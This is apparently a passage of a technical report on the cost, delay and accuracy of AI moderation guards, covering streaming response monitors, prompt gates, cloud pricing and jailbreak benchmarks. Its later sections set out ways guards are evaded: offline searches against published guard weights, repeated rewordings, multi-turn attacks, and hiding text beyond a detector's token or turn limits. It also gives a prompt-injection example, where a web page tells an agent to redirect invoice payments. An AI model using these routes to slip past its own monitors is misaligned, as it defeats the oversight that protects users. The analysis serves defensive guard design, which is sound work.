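All of the guards kept pace on average, but their margin depended on the speed of the main model. With the faster main model, the largest guard had only 0.3 milliseconds to spare, so small variations could push individual decisions past the deadline. With the slower main model, the same guard used less than a tenth of the available time.

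When the ratio is above one, Kavumba and colleagues estimate the extra tokens that reach the user as the ratio rounded up, minus one, so a ratio of 1.5 would let through one extra token. This assumes that the guard has caught up when the harmful token arrives. A guard that scores one token at a time falls further behind throughout the response. At a ratio of 1.5, the guard has scored only 100 tokens by the time the main model has written 150, so the user is 50 tokens ahead. The guard can limit this backlog by reading all the waiting tokens in one pass, which takes little longer than reading one.

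### Throughput is not delay

In their serving test, Lenin and colleagues report 0.37 milliseconds per token per stream, which is the guard's 23.7-millisecond step divided by its 64 responses. This figure measures throughput and is useful for working out how many processors a service needs. Each verdict still takes the full 23.7 milliseconds, because all 64 arrive together at the end of the step.

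A token that arrives just after a step starts also has to wait for the next step. If steps run back to back, its verdict can take up to about 47 milliseconds.

Lenin and colleagues note that the guard adds latency only when its step takes longer than the main model's. With 64 responses, the guard can keep up as long as each response grows by no more than about 42 tokens a second. If the main model takes 9.8 milliseconds per token, the guard's step takes 2.4 times as long, so the guard would fall behind. Mistakenly using 0.37 milliseconds instead of the step time gives a ratio of 0.04, which wrongly suggests that the guard is 25 times faster than it needs to be.

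The 2.4 figure only illustrates the mistake, because it combines times from two different set-ups. Even tests on the same type of processor can be hard to compare. On an H100 with a single response, the guard from Lenin and colleagues took 22.2 milliseconds per token, while the largest guard from Kavumba and colleagues took 9.5, although it has ten times as many parameters. Lenin and colleagues attribute most of their guard's time to kernel-launch overhead. Kavumba and colleagues used different software and a different kind of model, and they expect specialised serving software to speed up both their guards and their main models.

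The published times also measure different things:

| Reported time | What it covers |
|---|---|
| 37.6 ms (Ahmed and colleagues) | one complete prompt check |
| 36 ms (*SentGuard*) | one call that reads the prompt and the response so far |
| 2.4 to 9.5 ms (Kavumba and colleagues) | one new token from one response |
| 23.7 ms (Lenin and colleagues) | one new token from each of 64 responses |

The only reliable way to calculate the ratio is to run the guard and the main model on the service's own hardware, with its usual number of simultaneous responses. Some steps can still be slow when the average ratio is below one, so the slowest few percent are worth measuring too.

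### What the user sees before the stop

A guard that keeps pace with the model's output can still let harmful text through, because it may need to read several harmful tokens before it recognises them. Lenin and colleagues acknowledge that whenever their guard catches a harmful response, the model has already emitted the tokens between the start of the harmful text and the point where the guard fires. For the most severe harms, they recommend holding back a short buffer of text.

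The buffer keeps the newest B tokens off the screen, which reduces the number of harmful tokens the user sees by up to B. If the harm starts at token o, the guard fires on token f, and the main model writes L more tokens while the guard computes its verdict, the user sees f − o + 1 + L − B harmful tokens, or none if the result is negative.

If the harm starts at token 200 and a guard that keeps pace with generation flags it at token 212, the user sees 13 harmful tokens without a buffer. Holding back ten tokens reduces this to three, and holding back twenty reduces it to none. At 40 tokens a second, a twenty-token buffer delays the first words by half a second. With the two main models that Kavumba and colleagues timed, the delay would be about 0.2 seconds for one and 2 seconds for the other. The last words arrive with almost no delay because the service can release the whole buffer once the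 final check passes. The service has to hold text back before it is clear whether the response will turn harmful, so users with harmless questions wait too.

A faster guard reduces L but not f − o, the time it takes for enough evidence to appear. That time also depends on the rule for raising a flag. In their streaming tests, Kavumba and colleagues require two unsafe predictions in a row, a rule they take from Qwen Team. This prevents some false alarms from a single odd token but delays the stop by at least one token.

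The timing test used 813 harmful responses in which annotators had marked the sentence where the harm starts. The 8-billion-parameter guard flagged 92.6% of the responses by the end of that sentence, flagged 2.5% later, and never flagged the other 4.9%. Even when the guard flags a response in time by this measure, the user may already have read nearly all of the harmful sentence. The marked sentence was the first one in 91% of the responses, so the test provides little evidence about responses that turn harmful halfway through.

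SentGuard's buffer has the same limit. It holds each chunk until the guard has passed it, so slow computation never exposes the user to unchecked text. But the guard might pass chunks three and four and detect the harm only in chunk five, after the user has read the two earlier chunks.

Holding back more chunks gives the guard more evidence before any text appears. The detection rates below come from *SentGuard*, and the waiting times are estimates for ten-token chunks at 40 tokens a second. StreamSafe is a test set built by the same team, and its responses include the model's reasoning before its answer.

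| Chunks checked before any text appears | Wait for the first words | Harmful responses flagged by then, WildGuard's test set | The same, StreamSafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.29 s | 83.5% | 54.6% |
| 2 | 0.54 s | 88.7% | 89.8% |
| 4 | 1.04 s | 92.6% | 96.3% |
| 6 | 1.54 s | 94.4% | 99.8% |

Waiting an extra quarter of a second improves results a lot on StreamSafe, because many of its responses contain nothing harmful in the first chunk. On WildGuard's test set, the same wait adds about five percentage points, and another full second adds less than six more. The StreamSafe figures probably overstate the guard's performance, because the team trained it on data from the same collection.

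With larger chunks, a service must either delay text longer or show more of it unchecked. An example configuration in NVIDIA's *Working with Streaming Output* checks responses in chunks of 200 tokens. At 40 tokens a second, a service that held each chunk until it passed would show nothing for five seconds. The example instead turns on "stream_first", which sends text to the user before the check. Up to 200 tokens can then appear before the guard starts checking them, plus whatever the main model writes during the check.

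By default, OpenAI's guardrail library completes every check before it shows any output. In streaming mode, it checks the prompt first, then sends the response to the user while the response checks run in parallel. OpenAI warns in the library's documentation that violating content may appear briefly in this mode. It recommends streaming for low-risk applications where speed matters, and the default where the service needs high assurance.

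## Which side costs more in real traffic?

The worked example assumed that the prompt and the response were 500 tokens each. Real prompts are usually much longer than the responses to them. This can reverse the cost ranking, because a classifier that reads only the response may read far fewer tokens than a prompt gate.

### Prompts are much longer than responses

*State of AI* (2026) analyses usage records from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to models from many companies. By November 2025, the average prompt had grown from about 1,500 tokens to over 6,000, and the average response from about 150 to 400. Prompts are long because they contain everything the main model reads. This can include the developer's instructions, earlier turns of the conversation, documents and code. Requests that involve code often exceed 20,000 input tokens. Cunningham and colleagues at Anthropic also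 say that input makes up the vast majority of tokens processed.

The table shows how many tokens each kind of check reads. The 500-token response length in the last row is illustrative, because *State of AI* gives no response length for coding alone.

| Traffic | Prompt gate | Response-only classifier | Exchange classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| The example so far | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |
| OpenRouter average, earlier | 1,500 | 150 | 1,650 |
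| OpenRouter average, late 2025 | 6,000 | 400 | 6,400 |
| Coding request | 20,000 | 500 | 20,500 |

In the last row, the gate reads 40 times as many tokens as the response-only classifier. The exchange classifier reads only 2.5% more than the gate. A service that already checks the prompt can therefore use the same guard to check the response with little extra computation, provided the guard keeps its cache.

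A response-only classifier saves the most computation, but it judges the response without the prompt as context. According to Cunningham and colleagues, Anthropic's original Constitutional Classifiers used one anyway, alongside a separate classifier that read only the prompt.

Request lengths vary widely around these averages. *State of AI* reports that programming grew from about 11% of all tokens in early 2025 to over half by late November. If coding requests average 20,000 input tokens, they would make up only about one request in six, and the other requests would average about 3,800 tokens. By this rough estimate, even the other requests would have prompts several times as long as their responses. OpenRouter's users are mostly developers, so traffic on a consumer chat service could be quite different. The published figures are also not entirely consistent, since *State of AI* gives an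 average of about 5,400 tokens for prompt and response combined, which is less than its average for prompts alone.

### When fewer tokens still take longer

A response monitor receives its tokens one at a time, so it can take longer than a gate that reads far more tokens. If the 0.8-billion-parameter guard from the earlier example runs on the same laptop processor, the same formula gives about 1.6 seconds for a gate reading a 20,000-token prompt. A monitor that reads only the 500-token response takes about 3.1 seconds if it serves one conversation at a time.

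Batching reduces the monitor's processor time per conversation. With two responses in each batch, the monitor uses about as much as the gate. With 79, it uses 0.04 seconds, a fortieth of the gate's time. A post-hoc check of the response alone also takes 0.04 seconds, even without batching.

For the average OpenRouter request, the monitor needs five or six simultaneous responses to match the gate, because the prompt is shorter. These estimates exclude attention, which makes the gate compare less favorably on long prompts. If the guard had 24 ordinary attention layers, attention would add about 30% to the gate's operations on a 20,000-token prompt.

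Reasoning models, however, make responses longer. They write out intermediate steps before the answer, and *State of AI* counts those steps as part of the response. These models handled over half of OpenRouter's tokens by late 2025. If a model wrote 5,000 tokens of reasoning and a 500-token answer to a 500-token prompt, a response-only classifier that checked both the reasoning and the answer would read 11 times as many tokens as a gate that reads only the prompt. With a 6,000-token prompt, the two would read nearly the same number.

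A service that hides the reasoning from users can check only the answer. This saves computation, but the service could miss harmful plans in the reasoning. An agent could act on such a plan before it produces an answer.

### An agent needs many prompt checks

An agent works in a loop. The main model requests a tool, the service runs it and adds the result to the prompt, and the main model uses the longer prompt to choose the next step. Each tool result is new input, often from a web page or an email that a stranger wrote. A gate that checked only the user's first message would miss this text, so the gate has to run at every step.

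Suppose an agent takes 40 steps and each adds 2,000 tokens. If the gate rereads the whole history at every step, it reads 2,000 × (1 + 2 + ... + 40) tokens, or 1.64 million, compared with 80,000 if it reads only the new text.

| What the gate reads at each step | Tokens over 40 steps |
|---|---|
| Only the new text | 80,000 |
| The last four steps | 308,000 |
| The whole history | 1,640,000 |

Reading only the new text is about 20 times cheaper, but the gate can miss harm that depends on two separate passages. Suppose a web page at step 3 contains an instruction to pay all future invoices into a particular account, and an ordinary invoice arrives at step 30. The invoice contains nothing to flag, and the instruction might look like a company's normal payment policy unless the gate can compare it with the account number on the invoice. A gate that reads only the last four steps would also miss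 the connection.

A guard with a key-value cache can use the whole history while processing each of the 80,000 tokens only once, but it has to keep the cache for as long as the agent works. At the 98 kilobytes per token estimated earlier for a guard with 24 ordinary attention layers, the cache would reach about 7.9 gigabytes, roughly five times the size of the guard itself. Attention would also more than double the guard's operations at this length. A design like that of Lenin and colleagues, with ordinary attention in only six layers, would need a cache of about 2 gigabytes under the same assumptions.

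Repeated checks also add delay. If the gate runs before the main model at every step of a 40-step task, a 40-millisecond gate adds 1.6 seconds in total, and a 600-millisecond gate adds 24 seconds.

The line between prompt and response is less clear in an agent, because what the main model writes at one step becomes part of its input at the next. A gate that reads all new input therefore also checks the model's own output, but one step late, when the service may already have run a tool the model requested. To stop a harmful action, such as deleting a customer's files, the service has to check the tool request before running the tool.

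### The same guards on prompts and on responses

Token counts can't show how well each check works or what it costs to run on real hardware. In *BELLS-O*, Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia (2026) tested 33 moderation systems from 17 developers, some of them specialised guards and others general-purpose models instructed to act as classifiers. They ran 24 of the systems on prompts and 23 on responses, and tested the rest only on jailbreaks and prompt injections.

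The prompt set has 1,100 harmful prompts, 100 in each of 11 categories, and 300 harmless ones. The response set matches it one to one but leaves out hate speech, so it has 1,000 harmful prompt-response pairs and 300 harmless ones. Waibl and colleagues dropped that category because hateful prompts are mostly statements, and a model's reply tends to agree with them without adding new harmful information.

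The results for both tests are averages over five runs. In the table below, the detection rates for prompts are averages of the published rates for the ten categories that the two sets share. The choice of categories affects the comparison for several systems. For example, Qwen Team's guard detects 94.9% of harmful prompts when hate speech is included, which makes it look slightly better on responses, but there is no real difference once hate speech is excluded.

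| System | Harmful prompts flagged | Harmful pairs flagged | Harmless prompts flagged | Harmless pairs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard, 8 billion parameters | 95.9% | 95.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| PolyGuard-Qwen | 93.9% | 94.3% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 95.4% | 94.6% | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.0% | 95.4% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Ministral 3B | 93.1% | 96.1% | 1.7% | 6.9% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 73.2% | 82.3% | 2.0% | 2.7% |
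| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 65.0% | 92.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The first three systems perform about equally well on prompts and responses. Claude Haiku 4.5, a general-purpose model, does much better on responses. It flagged 38% of the self-harm prompts but 89% of the corresponding prompt-response pairs. The prompt labels may partly explain this gap. Someone who asks about an overdose needs help, so it isn't obvious that a classifier should call the question harmful, but an answer that lists lethal doses clearly is harmful.

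The instruction may matter too. Waibl and colleagues gave all the general-purpose models the same short request for a verdict. In a separate test on prompts, a longer instruction raised the accuracy of a related model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, from 74.5% to 84.5%.

With only 300 harmless items, a measured false positive rate of 0.0% is compatible with a true rate of up to 1.3%. Waibl and colleagues also excluded borderline requests, so false positive rates in real traffic are likely to be higher.

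The team measured costs and delays separately, one item at a time. They ran local guards on an H100 and called the others over the internet from a single machine in the United States.

| System | Seconds per prompt | Seconds per pair | Dollars per 1,000 prompts | Dollars per 1,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard, 8 billion parameters | 0.19 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.09 |
| PolyGuard-Qwen | 0.17 | 0.37 | 0.11 | 0.24 |
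| gpt-oss-120b | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.04 | 1.12 | 0.49 | 0.95 |
| Ministral 3B | 0.43 | 0.44 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.11 | 0.39 |

Of the 20 systems with prices for both sides, 14 cost more to the nearest cent when checking prompt-response pairs than when checking prompts alone, four cost less, and two cost the same. Qwen3Guard costs less on pairs, even though it has to read more text. At this scale, the time taken to start the guard and write the verdict probably affects the cost more than the length of the text does. Local costs closely follow running time, at about $2.40 per hour of processor use.

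Batching removes most of that overhead. Qwen3Guard's cost falls to $0.004 per 1,000 prompts and $0.011 per 1,000 pairs, so response moderation now costs more. When batched, nine of the ten local guards cost 1.4 to 7.6 times as much per pair as per prompt. This fits the earlier arithmetic for short prompts, where an exchange classifier processes much more text than a gate.

These results are a fair comparison of two single checks on short, finished texts. They don't show what it costs to monitor a response during generation, because each system judged the complete response once. Waibl and colleagues also didn't test long conversations, agents or real traffic, where prompts become much longer than responses.

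The detection rates are harder to compare. The team generated the responses with a model that had no safety training, then had another model paraphrase them, which removed some of the original hedging. In the resulting set, an answer is harmful exactly when its prompt is, whereas most malicious prompts in the corpus of Mishra and colleagues got safe answers. Because prompts and answers always match in the team's set, it can't be used to measure how many harmful responses a prompt gate would miss, or how many useful answers it would block.

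### What Amazon charges for each check

A developer who buys moderation from a cloud provider pays the provider's price, whatever the check costs to run. Amazon Bedrock, part of Amazon's cloud division AWS, runs models from many companies and offers optional guards. AWS's *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works* describes the order of the checks. The service first checks the prompt against all the developer's policies at once. If it blocks the prompt, it discards the main model's work and returns a preset message. Otherwise, it checks the response, then delivers it, replaces it or masks the sensitive parts.

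What the developer pays depends on where the block happens:

| Outcome | Prompt check | Main model | Response check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt blocked | charged | not charged | not charged |
| Response blocked | charged | charged | charged |
| Nothing blocked | charged | charged | charged |

Moderation can save money by blocking a prompt, but not by blocking a response. However, with OpenAI's agent toolkit in its default parallel mode, a developer who pays by the token may still pay for the main model's work on a blocked prompt.

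AWS charges for content filters by text unit, which is up to 1,000 characters. The filters cost $0.15 per 1,000 units for both prompts and responses, according to AWS's price list, *Amazon Bedrock*. AWS cut the price by 80% to reach this level in December 2024, as *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails reduces pricing by up to 85%* (2024) announced.

One of AWS's examples is a customer support chatbot that handles 1,000 queries an hour. The average query has 200 characters, or one unit, and the average response has 1,500 characters, or two units. With content filters alone, the prompt checks cost $0.15 an hour and the response checks cost $0.30. AWS's total is $0.90 because its example also includes a filter for topics the developer wants to avoid, which costs the same as the content filters.

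The next table also applies the content-filter price to longer requests, with GPT-5.6 Sol as the main model at $5.50 per million input tokens and $33 per million output tokens. It assumes four characters per token, no reasoning and no discount for repeated input.

| 1,000 requests | Prompt checks | Response checks | Main model |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS's chatbot | $0.15 | $0.30 | $12.65 |
| OpenRouter average (6,000 tokens in, 400 out) | $3.60 | $0.30 | $46.20 |
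| Coding request (20,000 in, 500 out) | $12.00 | $0.30 | $126.50 |

Response checks cost twice as much as prompt checks for the chatbot, but a fortieth as much for the coding requests. Both have the same price per unit, so the difference comes only from the amount of text. AWS doesn't bill for any extra processor time it might use to read a response token by token.

For the chatbot, the prompt check pays for itself if it correctly blocks about 1.2% of requests, because each block saves the charges for the main model and the response check. The break-even rate is much higher with a cheaper main model. At $0.14 per million input tokens and $0.40 per million output tokens, Gemma 4 31B would answer all 1,000 chatbot queries for about $0.16. The two content checks together would cost almost three times as much as the model, and the prompt check would have to block about a third of requests to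 break even.

A service with enough traffic could pay much less by running its own guard. In tests by Waibl and colleagues, running Qwen3Guard with batching cost about a thirty-fifth of what AWS charges for a short prompt. Without batching, it cost $0.13 per 1,000 prompts, close to AWS's $0.15. The Qwen3Guard figures don't include the cost of staff or of hardware idle between requests.

AWS also sells the content filter and a detector for prompt attacks separately through another interface, at $0.07 per 1,000 units for the filter and $0.08 for the detector. If a developer used both on prompts and only the content filter on responses, the chatbot's prompt checks would cost $0.15 an hour and its response checks $0.14.

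For the 40-step agent, the standard content filter would cost about $0.05 per task if it read only new text, and $0.98 if it reread the whole history. The main model also rereads the history, but cached input for GPT-5.6 Sol costs $0.55 per million tokens, a tenth of the normal price. AWS lists no discount for text the filter has already checked, and its standard price works out to about $0.60 per million tokens. Rereading the history would therefore cost about $0.94 for the filter and $0.86 for the main model.

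## How is a prompt gate built, and how well does it detect jailbreaks?

A prompt gate checks a whole prompt, then passes it, blocks it, or sends it on for another check. The gate can be a small model that outputs a score, a language model that writes a label, or a classifier that runs on a model's internal activations. Developers tested these designs on different prompts and defined a bad prompt differently, so comparing the published error rates doesn't show which design works best.

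### A small encoder that outputs a score

Datta and Rajasekar (2025), in *JavelinGuard*, describe five gates built on encoders, which are language models that read text but don't write any. The simplest one works in three steps:

1. An encoder with 395 million parameters processes all the prompt's tokens in parallel and produces a vector (a list of numbers) for each. A token's vector reflects the words after it as well as the words before it.
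2. The gate averages these vectors into one.
3. A small output layer turns the average into a score, which the service compares with a threshold.

By the two-operations rule, a 500-token prompt takes about 0.4 trillion operations, half as many as the 0.8-billion-parameter guard in the earlier example.

Raudra, the version Datta and Rajasekar recommend for overall performance, replaces the plain average with a weighted one, so a few telling words can outweigh a long harmless passage. It learns separate weights for jailbreaks and for prompt injections. On JavelinBench, a set of 3,927 prompts that the company built to include many borderline cases, Raudra flagged 1.9% of the safe prompts and missed 8.7% of the malicious ones. Each check took about 39 milliseconds. GPT-4o, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, flagged only 0.4% of the safe prompts but missed 30% of the malicious ones, and took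 about 800 milliseconds. Datta and Rajasekar gave GPT-4o a short, untuned instruction, so a better instruction might narrow the gap.

Results on other test sets vary a lot. On BIPIA, which tests for malicious instructions hidden in outside material such as web pages, Raudra flagged 22% of the safe texts and missed 13% of the attacks, though the set has only 125 items. On prompts from garak, a tool that generates attacks, it was almost perfect, but its training data included garak prompts, so this result is weak evidence of how well it detects unfamiliar attacks.

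Datta and Rajasekar trained these gates to detect tricks, such as an order to ignore earlier instructions, and not to treat harmful content in itself as a jailbreak. A plain question about how to build a bomb contains no trick, so a gate like this could pass it without making an error under this definition. To block such questions, a service needs a gate trained to recognise harmful requests.

### A language model that writes a label

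*HaloGuard 1.0* describes such a gate, a generative classifier from Astroware AI with versions of 0.8 billion and 4 billion parameters. The classifier reads the prompt and writes one of 75 short labels, each of which combines a verdict with a policy category. The probability the model assigns to the label serves as a confidence score, and each label has its own threshold, so the service can be stricter about some harms than others.

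Writing a label adds little delay because the guard does it only once. If the label is five tokens long, the guard needs four decode steps after prefill, which already produces the first token. On the laptop processor from the earlier example, these steps add about 25 milliseconds to a 40-millisecond prefill for a 500-token prompt, and increase the number of operations by less than 1%. A monitor that wrote such a label after every token of a 500-token response would need the 2,500 extra steps counted earlier, which would take about 16 seconds.

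The developers generated prompts to fit 46 written policies, which divide into 2,940 subcategories. Of the policies, 29 describe harms such as fraud or chemical weapons, and 17 describe ordinary harmless traffic such as programming or news. The resulting 1.26 million prompts are 35% harmful, 48% harmless but close to a harmful topic, and 17% ordinary.

Much of the second group comes from harmless counterparts that the developers wrote for each harmful subcategory. Each counterpart keeps the topic and much of the vocabulary but changes the intent. For example, "accelerant" and "ignition point" can appear both in a request for help with arson and in a question about how investigators trace a fire. If these words appeared only in the harmful prompts, the guard could learn to flag them regardless of the user's intent.

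The developers also applied role-play framings and encodings such as Base64 to both harmful and harmless prompts, so that a disguise alone would not count as evidence of harm. An early version of the guard flagged the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" with near certainty, because the team had translated only the harmful prompts into other languages.

### How far to trust HaloGuard's figures

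Across seven public benchmarks, the 0.8-billion-parameter model has an average F1 of 90.9, a false positive rate of 4.3% and a false negative rate of 9.5%. PolyGuard-Qwen, the best of the other open guards compared, has 7 billion parameters and an average F1 of 87.0. All these figures come from the company's own report.

Part of the guard's lead may come from training on data similar to the benchmarks. The developers used prompts from the training portions of WildGuard, ToxicChat and Aegis 2.0, which also supply test sets, as models of style and as difficult examples. They kept the test prompts out of training, but the guard's two largest leads over the best rival are on ToxicChat (about eight points) and WildGuard's test set (about seven). On the original Aegis set, which supplied far fewer prompts, it trails the best rival by almost five points.

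The report also gives inconsistent figures for some error rates. For the 4-billion-parameter model, one table lists a false positive rate of 4.7% and a false negative rate of 7.7%, while another lists 3.5% and 9.6%. So it is unclear whether the larger model mainly catches more harm or mainly raises fewer false alarms.

The developers argue that many of the smaller model's apparent misses are labelling mistakes in the benchmarks. They reviewed 1,420 cases in which the guard and a benchmark disagreed, and judged that the benchmark was wrong in 77% of the apparent misses but only 3% of the apparent false alarms. For example, one benchmark labelled the prompt "Tell me a joke about men" as harmful. Correcting the labels lowers the false negative rate from 9.5% to 3.1%.

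That example is convincing, but the corrected rate is probably too low. The developers applied their own policy and reviewed only the prompts on which the guard and the benchmark disagreed, so they would have missed any harmful prompt that both labeled safe.

Performance also depends heavily on language. In a multilingual test, the smaller model flagged 68.5% of harmless prompts in Indic languages and 62.7% in Southeast Asian ones. The English rate is 22.1% in the table for this test but 4.3% in the accompanying text. A service with many users in India could not rely on the headline figure.

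Long prompts cause a different problem, because the developers trained the guard on inputs of at most 1,200 tokens and the average prompt on OpenRouter is about 6,000. *HaloGuard 1.0* proposes splitting a long prompt into overlapping windows and flagging the whole prompt if any window is flagged. If the gate cut off the excess instead, an attacker could put the harmful request after the cut. With 1,024-token windows that start every 512 tokens, a 6,000-token prompt needs 11 windows, so the guard reads about 11,000 tokens.

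Each window is another chance for a false alarm. If every window had a 4.3% false positive rate and the errors were independent, the guard would flag 38% of harmless 6,000-token prompts. Errors in overlapping windows are likely to coincide, so the true figure should be lower. Even so, a rate measured on short prompts doesn't apply to long ones. The report recommends the windows mainly for checks that run in the background, where delay matters less.

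### A classifier that reads hidden states

Both designs above judge the prompt with a model trained as a guard. A gate can instead run the prompt through an ordinary language model and apply a small classifier to the model's hidden states, the vectors that its layers compute for each token. The classifier is trained on the hidden states of harmful and harmless prompts, and it decides whether to block the prompt before the main model writes anything.

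The idea is plausible because even when a jailbreak hides a request from a filter, the model must still be able to understand the request to answer it. In *SoK*, a survey of jailbreak attacks and defences, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) plotted hidden states from a late layer of a model and found that jailbreak prompts fell in a different region from harmless ones.

They also tested one such detector, Hidden State Guard, alongside four other defences. They used 13 attack methods to turn 200 harmful goals from HarmBench, a standard set, into jailbreaks against two open models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. An automated judge decided whether each answer fulfilled the harmful goal, a second judge checked those decisions, and human reviewers settled disagreements.

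They measure the defence success rate, (a − d) / a, where a is the attack's success rate without the defence and d is its success rate with it. A defence that cuts an attack's success rate from 80% to 20% scores 75%. The table shows six of the 13 attacks, with Llama Guard for comparison.

| Attack | Method | Hidden State Guard (Mistral / Llama) | Llama Guard (Mistral / Llama) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPTFuzzer | Mutates ready-made jailbreak templates | 99% / 100% | 98% / 96% |
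| PAIR | A second model keeps rewriting the prompt | 96% / 97% | 25% / 0% |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | A second model builds up a library of strategies | 99% / 100% | 31% / 0% |
| PAP | Uses persuasion | 100% / 100% | 33% / 36% |
| ActorBreaker | Spreads the request over several turns | 32% / 46% | 21% / 52% |
| Multijail | Uses other languages | 20% / 49% | 87% / 72% |

Xu and colleagues write that the detector reduced success to nearly zero for nine of eleven attacks. But their table lists 13 attacks, and the detector scores at least 96% on both models against all except ActorBreaker and Multijail. ActorBreaker succeeded on 76% of the goals against Mistral without a defence, so a 32% reduction still leaves it succeeding on about half.

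The survey covers false alarms in much less detail. Xu and colleagues used mathematics, logic and factual questions to test whether each defence harmed ordinary use, and found little or no loss of accuracy with Hidden State Guard. Few of these questions are likely to resemble a harmful request, so a detector that blocked every question about arson investigation could do just as well on this test.

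They also conclude that filtering prompts works better than fixing responses. The response defence they tested, Aligner, rewrites the main model's answers, which took about 30 seconds and sometimes spoiled correct ones. They did not test a classifier that monitors responses, so the conclusion doesn't apply to one.

Reading hidden states could take very little extra computation if the service took them from the main model's own prefill, which it has to run anyway. But the detector in the survey needed an extra pass through a 7-billion-parameter model and added 3.2 seconds per request, compared with 0.8 seconds for Llama Guard. One pass over a few hundred tokens shouldn't take that long, so the delay probably comes more from the software than from the design.

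### Attackers who adapt to the guard

A high score against 13 published attacks doesn't show how well a guard would detect prompts from someone trying to get past it. The attacks were built to make a main model comply. Some adapt, as PAIR does by rewriting its prompt after each failure, but none specifically searches for a prompt whose hidden states look harmless.

An attacker who has a copy of the guard can run that search offline by adjusting the prompt until the guard's score falls below the threshold while the main model still complies. Publishing a guard's weights makes this easier. An attacker without a copy can still learn by observing which prompts the service blocks.

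Repeated attempts can defeat a guard that usually works. If a guard had a 9.5% chance of missing each new version of a harmful prompt, independently of the others, an attacker would have a 63% chance of getting at least one of ten versions through, and a 95% chance with thirty. Real misses are correlated, because a guard that flags a request in one wording often flags it in another. The main model may also refuse a version that gets through. But an attacker who learns from each failure should do better than one who guesses at random.

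A service can count each account's blocked prompts and slow down or suspend an account that has many in a short time. Nine blocked prompts in ten minutes are stronger evidence of an attack than one. Counting works less well against an attacker with many accounts, and it doesn't work against one who searches for jailbreaks offline.

None of these projects has established how well its guard resists attacks. Xu and colleagues say that defences based on hidden states still need testing against attackers who target them. *HaloGuard 1.0* describes continuous attempts to break its guard, but leaves it to future work to measure whether successive versions become harder to break.

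### Jailbreaks spread over several turns

ActorBreaker, a multi-turn attack, got past Hidden State Guard more often than most other attacks. A user might ask about a chemical's ingredients, then about reaction conditions, then about purification. Each question could come from a student, and only together do they suggest that the user is trying to make the chemical.

A gate could reread the whole conversation at every turn, but attention becomes expensive on long texts. Hu, Salih and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations*, split the work between two models:

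1. An encoder with 278 million parameters processes each turn separately, up to 256 tokens of it. It produces one summary vector for the turn and one vector for each token.
2. A four-layer model reads the summaries of up to 24 recent turns, each marked with its position and speaker. It compares the turns with one another and can look back at individual tokens in any of them.
3. An output layer turns the result into the probability that the conversation is a jailbreak.

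Reading 24 turns of 256 tokens as one text takes about 37.7 million attention comparisons per layer. Encoding the turns separately takes about 1.6 million, and the four-layer model adds relatively little. A service could also store the vectors for earlier turns and encode only the new turn.

The team, from the security company Zscaler, tested the detector on 14,038 conversations:

| Detector | Jailbreaks caught | Safe conversations flagged |
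|---|---|---|
| Full detector | 92.1% | 2.8% |
| Same encoder, with the turn summaries averaged | 75.6% | 4.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 78.3% | 5.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, reading only the last four turns | 36.2% | 3.4% |

The second row is the most informative comparison, because that detector uses the same type of encoder as Hu and colleagues' detector and differs mainly in how it combines the turns. It averages them, which loses their order and dilutes one revealing turn among many harmless ones. The comparison with the general-purpose models is less fair, because Hu and colleagues trained their detector on 98,626 conversations, many of which use the same kinds of attack as the test, though they removed test conversations that overlapped with the training set.

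This detector reads the whole conversation up to the last user message, including the main model's earlier replies, so it is not purely a prompt gate. In the training data, a conversation counts as a jailbreak if any of those replies contains harmful content that the user elicited. The detector may therefore sometimes recognise an attack that has already succeeded. The results give one verdict per conversation and don't show how early the detector would have flagged the attack.

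An attacker could also exploit its length limits by putting the important part of a message after token 256, or by waiting until the revealing turns are more than 24 turns back.

### Why most flags can be wrong

Harmful prompts make up a far larger share of benchmarks than of the traffic most services receive. In the multi-turn test, 42% of the conversations are jailbreaks. Suppose a service receives one million requests, of which 0.1% are harmful. The 0.1% is an assumption, because a reliable figure for real traffic is hard to find.

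At HaloGuard's benchmark error rates, the gate would catch 905 of the 1,000 harmful requests and miss 95. It would also flag 4.3% of the 999,000 harmless ones, or about 43,000, so only about one flag in 48 would be correct. The next table shows results for different harmful shares at the same error rates.

| Share of requests that are harmful | Harmful requests caught | Harmless requests flagged | Flags that are correct |
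|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 905 | about 43,000 | 2% |
| 1% | 9,050 | about 42,600 | 18% |
| 10% | 90,500 | 38,700 | 70% |

If 0.1% of requests were harmful, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.09% for even half the flags to be correct. Catching every harmful request would barely help, because it would add only 95 correct flags.

Datta and Rajasekar count 204 jailbreaks among ToxicChat's 10,165 prompts, or 2%. Raudra caught about 197 of the jailbreaks and also flagged about 110 other prompts, so roughly 64% of its flags were correct.

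The figure of 43,000 is probably too high for HaloGuard on ordinary English traffic, because benchmark prompts are harder than most real requests. Test designers deliberately include harmless questions about weapons, drugs or hacking, while most real users want help with code or an email. Suppose 1% of harmless requests are as difficult as benchmark prompts, and HaloGuard flags 4.3% of those but only 0.1% of the rest. It would then flag about 1,400 harmless requests, and 39% of all flags would be correct.

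In that example, about 70% of the false alarms still come from the easy requests, because there are so many of them. The false-alarm rate on ordinary traffic therefore matters more than the benchmark rate, and small tests can't measure it. Testers would have to run almost 4,000 ordinary prompts without a false alarm to show that a guard flags fewer than 0.1% of such prompts, and Waibl and colleagues used only 300.

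### Escalating instead of refusing

If only 2% of flags are correct, a service that refuses every flagged request refuses about 47 harmless requests for each harmful one it stops. It can instead use a flag to trigger a closer check. *HaloGuard 1.0* suggests blocking a cyberattack request automatically when confidence is high, and sending a less certain request for regulated advice to a larger classifier or a human reviewer.

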